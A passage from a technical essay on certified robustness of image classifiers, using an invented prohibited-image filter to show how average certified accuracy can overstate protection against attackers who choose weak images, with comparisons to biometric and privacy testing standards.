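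Dual randomized smoothing (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ for each input but avoids the limit by keeping σ constant around each image. A separate smoothed network selects σ and is certified to select the same value for every input within a certain distance of the image. The ordinary proof holds within that distance, so the final radius is the smaller of that distance and the radius the ordinary proof gives.

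This method helps mainly at large radii. On ImageNet, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 would find slightly more uncertified images under it than under denoised smoothing with a fixed σ. An image that the classifier gets wrong at every available σ still has a certified radius of zero.

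## How to word and support the claim in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about a system, such as that it is safe enough to use. It sets out each step and assumption so that a regulator or customer can check them.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual form of an assurance case, in which a top claim rests on narrower claims and those rest on evidence. Any assumption that needs its own justification becomes a side-claim. British regulations require assurance cases for nuclear energy. With a certified classifier, the hard part is wording a claim that certified accuracy can support.

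### Three claims about one filter

Suppose a website uses a classifier to block prohibited images (all figures for this filter are invented). Its developer tests the filter on 10,000 recent uploads, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and tries to certify each one at an l2 budget of 0.5. Certified accuracy is 70% overall but 45% on prohibited images. Of the 550 prohibited images without a certificate, the filter lets 150 through even when nobody has altered them, and recognises the other 400 in their unaltered form.

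The developer might make any of three claims:

1. If someone changes a randomly drawn upload by at most 0.5, the filter classifies it correctly at least 69% of the time.
2. If someone changes a randomly drawn prohibited image by at most 0.5, the filter blocks it at least 42% of the time.
3. The filter blocks every prohibited image that an attacker may choose, after any change of at most 0.5.

The first claim requires a random sample of real uploads, correct labels and valid certificates. The figure is 69% instead of 70% to allow for sampling error at 95% confidence. The claim has little to do with security, because nine tenths of the test images are harmless and nobody needs to disguise those to get them past the filter.

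The second claim needs the same evidence for prohibited images alone, sampled from those people actually try to upload. The margin of error is larger because there are only 1,000 of these images. This is the right claim if each attacker must use one particular image.

The third claim needs a certificate for every prohibited image an attacker could start from, which is feasible only if the developer has a complete list. Alternatively, the website could refuse uncertified uploads, but the developer would then have to show that the filter recognises every prohibited image when it is unaltered. The claim is false for this filter, because 150 prohibited images in the test passed it unaltered.

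All three claims also assume that nobody changes an image by more than an l2 distance of 0.5, and the developer needs evidence for that. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, in which attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. Such edits can easily exceed the 0.5 limit. A developer could check past attempts to evade the filter before relying on this assumption.

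### The step that fails

Suppose the developer offers the overall figure as evidence about an attacker who may choose any image, and claims only that the attacker will fail 70% of the time. Leaving sampling error aside, the argument would go like this:

1. The filter has valid certificates at 0.5 for 7,000 of 10,000 test images.
2. The test images are a random sample of uploads, so about 70% of all uploads would have a certificate.
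3. The attacker's starting point therefore has a 70% chance of having one.
4. The attacker changes it by at most 0.5, so the filter classifies it correctly at least 70% of the time.

Step 3 fails because it treats the attacker's image as a random upload, when the attacker wants a prohibited image that the filter handles badly. Dong and colleagues list five kinds of step used in assurance cases. One is substitution, which replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Step 3 is a substitution, but the image an attacker chooses is not equivalent to a random upload.

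Replacing 70% with 45% corrects for the class of the image but not for the attacker's choice of image within that class. The developer still has to state an assumption, such as "Each attacker has one particular image to upload and cannot switch to another." A test set cannot establish this, so the evidence has to come from knowledge of who the attackers are and what they want.

If attackers can examine a few images before choosing one, the assurance case should state how many. With three random prohibited images, the chance that all three have certificates is only 9%. With five, an attacker has a 56% chance of finding one that passes unmodified.

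### Reliability weighted by use

Engineers who assess software reliability weight failures by how often they will occur in use. The weights come from an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs that a system will receive. The same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another because they use it differently. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models.

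Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses a classic study of nine IBM software products to show why the weights matter. About a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. For ordinary users, removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. But an attacker who finds one of the rare faults and can supply the input that triggers it can cause a failure every day.

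Dong and colleagues developed a version for classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into m small cells and calculate the chance of an error on the next input as:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

Here λᵢ is the share of inputs in cell i that the classifier gets wrong, and Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell. In a simple task, classifying points in a square divided into 62,500 cells, the plain average of the cells' error rates was 0.30%, but the average weighted by Opᵢ was 0.49%, because the points fell more often in cells with higher error rates.

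An attacker can defeat this calculation by choosing the perturbation or the starting point. A cell's λᵢ is the chance that a random point in it causes an error, so λᵢ can be close to zero even when the cell contains a few adversarial examples that an attacker can find. An attacker who chooses the starting point puts all the weight on the worst cell. Certificates address the choice of perturbation but not the choice of starting point, because certified accuracy still weights starting points by how often they appear in the test set.

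Dong and colleagues use probabilities because, they argue, every practical application accepts some risk and robustness to all changes of all inputs is rarely achievable. This argument is reasonable for accidents, where nobody is looking for the worst cell. They also assume that the data represent actual use, but acknowledge that this may not hold because developers often collect equal numbers of each class for training.

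The filter's overall certified accuracy depends on what its users upload. If prohibited images rise from a tenth of uploads to half, certified accuracy falls from 70% to 59%, even though the filter hasn't changed. An attacker who keeps submitting one uncertified image can push it even lower.

Newer methods allow for some uncertainty about use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the operational profile from a log of past inputs and gives an interval for each kind of input, which narrows as the log grows. This accounts for the risk of misjudging ordinary use from too little data, but not for an attacker who changes the profile, because even a long log of past uploads can't show what people will upload once they know of a weak image.

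Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability from security, which normally needs an explicit description of the attacker. Zhao writes that reliability claims complement security arguments but do not replace them. In the example, a reliability argument can support the first claim, and it can also support the second if the developer has a realistic profile of the prohibited images that people try to upload.

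The same problem arises when a case combines several safeguards. Dong and colleagues use fault trees, diagrams that show how component failures combine to make a whole system fail. Suppose human moderators check everything the filter lets through and would miss 20% of all prohibited images. If the filter lets through at most 58% and the two fail independently, a random prohibited image has at most about a 12% chance of getting past both. If the same images are hard for both, that chance could be as high as 20%. An attacker who can choose any image needs only one that gets past both, and can then succeed every time.

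### Whether a better average is worth having

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" (measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer) than actual security. The word "guarantee" suggests protection against attacks in general, but a certificate covers only small changes to one input, and it can be just as valid for a wrong answer as for a right one. Cullen and colleagues worry that a company that trusts its certificates will see no need for other protection.

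A claim that gives a budget without the distance measure is incomplete, because a certificate under one measure may not cover an attack limited under another. For example, an l2 certificate of 0.5 for a 224 × 224 colour image does not cover an attacker who changes every value by a single brightness step, since that change has an l2 size of 1.5.

Cullen and colleagues discuss the opposing view that any certified improvement makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes a fuller case for certification. It treats robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and certification as a way out of the cycle in which new attacks keep breaking new defences.

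Cullen and colleagues accept that partial improvements are real, but argue that people will overestimate them and that this could lead companies to neglect other defences. They compare certification with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a system reveals about any one person's data, whose formal guarantee companies may use as advertising. But they cite no study of how people who deploy certified classifiers understand them, so how often people overestimate the improvements is unknown.

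How much an improvement helps depends on how many images the attacker can choose from. Suppose retraining raises the filter's certified accuracy on prohibited images from 45% to 60%. For attackers who each have to use one particular image, the bound on the chance of success falls from 55% to 40%. For an attacker who can pick the best of ten images, it falls only from 99.97% to 99.4%.

The warning about false security applies mainly to attackers who can choose their starting input, and the opposing view is right about the rest. Cullen and colleagues want researchers to present certificates as limited assurances, tied to a specific threat model, perturbation bound and data distribution. That advice is sound, but a developer could appear to follow it by writing "l2 changes of up to 0.5 on our test set" without mentioning who picks the starting input. The threat model should include this.

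### Fields that report the weakest case

Tests of fingerprint and face scanners already separate the average from the weakest case. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) is an international standard for testing whether a scanner can detect fakes. It groups fakes into "species", such as all artificial fingerprints made from the same materials in the same way. It defines an error rate for each species, the share of those fakes that the detector wrongly accepts as genuine. It also defines a measure for the highest of these rates among species within a given attack potential, which reflects the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation.

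The standard illustrates the difference with two detectors tested on ten species. The first catches every fake from nine species and none from the tenth, which averages 90%. The second catches 85% of the fakes from each species. The first is worse for security, because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get past it every time. It would be the better choice only if something prevented attackers from using that species.

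The closest equivalent for a classifier is worst-class certified accuracy. A species contains many individual fakes, and some work better than others, so even its error rate is an average. The list of species is also never complete. According to ISO/IEC, a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprint from current materials, and error rates measured on them would not apply to new species. A developer who divides prohibited images into kinds has the same problem.

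Privacy researchers have measured the risk to the most exposed single record. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, attacked models trained on CIFAR-10 while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the images that were not in the training data. The attack identified 4% of the training images overall. With the same limit on false positives, it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image, measured over 20,000 training runs.

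They also describe a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals whether one chosen person's record is in the training data and nothing about anyone else's. That person has no privacy, but adding other people's records can make the average leakage arbitrarily small. Certified accuracy has the same weakness. If the filter's developer added 10,000 easy images to the test set and certified all of them, overall certified accuracy would rise from 70% to 85%, but the attacker could still choose any of the weak images.

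Privacy and robustness researchers look at the weakest case for different reasons. A person whose record leaks is not helped by other people's records staying private, even if the attacker did not choose that record in advance. In robustness, the weakest image matters because an attacker can choose it. Privacy researchers also have an easier task, because the records at risk are in a known training set, whereas new prohibited images appear all the time.

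Training 20,000 models is rarely practical, so Aerni and colleagues suggest testing on canaries, which are records chosen to resemble the most exposed ones. For ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a test with 500 deliberately mislabeled images and 64 models measured leakage close to that of the most exposed image. Using the 500 most exposed real images instead gave a success rate of only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

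The filter's developer could similarly collect prohibited images that are likely to be weak, such as dim or blurred photographs. Zhao distinguishes this testing, which looks for faults, from testing that estimates how often failures will occur. One set of images can serve both purposes if the developer corrects for how common each kind of image is.

Suppose dim and blurred photographs make up 5% of the prohibited images that people upload. The developer tests 500 of these and certifies 50, then tests 500 others and certifies 234. The share certified in the combined sample is 28%, but that is far too low as an estimate for a random prohibited image, because half of the sample is dim or blurred. Weighting the two results by how common the kinds are gives:

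0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 46.8% = 45%

The developer can use the 45% to support the second claim. The 10% belongs in the case as a separate result, since it applies to an attacker who knows to choose dim photographs.

### What current standards require

General standards for AI security are less specific than the one for biometric scanners. NIST's guide notes that randomized smoothing usually certifies only some of the test samples. In its discussion of evaluation, NIST warns that results from different papers are often not comparable because their assumptions and methods differ. It recommends that researchers try to break their own defences and measure accuracy and robustness together. In that discussion, NIST does not ask researchers to report results by class or state who picks the starting point.

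Certified accuracy is an average over inputs. Readers could easily mistake it for a worst-case figure, because NIST describes accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers and operators to make sure that AI systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks. They must test systems before release, and the standard recommends independent security testers. It does not specify a robustness measure or a perturbation budget, or require a result for the weakest class. ETSI's guidance on assessing conformity is in a separate document.

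Some of its other requirements could still require the filter's developer to report more than the average. If a developer cannot resolve a security threat, it must tell the system's operator, who must tell the users. Operators must also give users guidance that covers the system's limitations and possible failures. A developer that reported only the 70%, and left out that 15% of prohibited images passed unchanged, would find it hard to argue that it had met these requirements.

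But reporting weaknesses to every user can help attackers. Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The biometric standard offers a workable compromise by letting testers publish a summary without sensitive details, such as how to make a successful fake. The website could likewise publish the 45% and the 15%, and give the list of images that failed only to the operator and its auditors.
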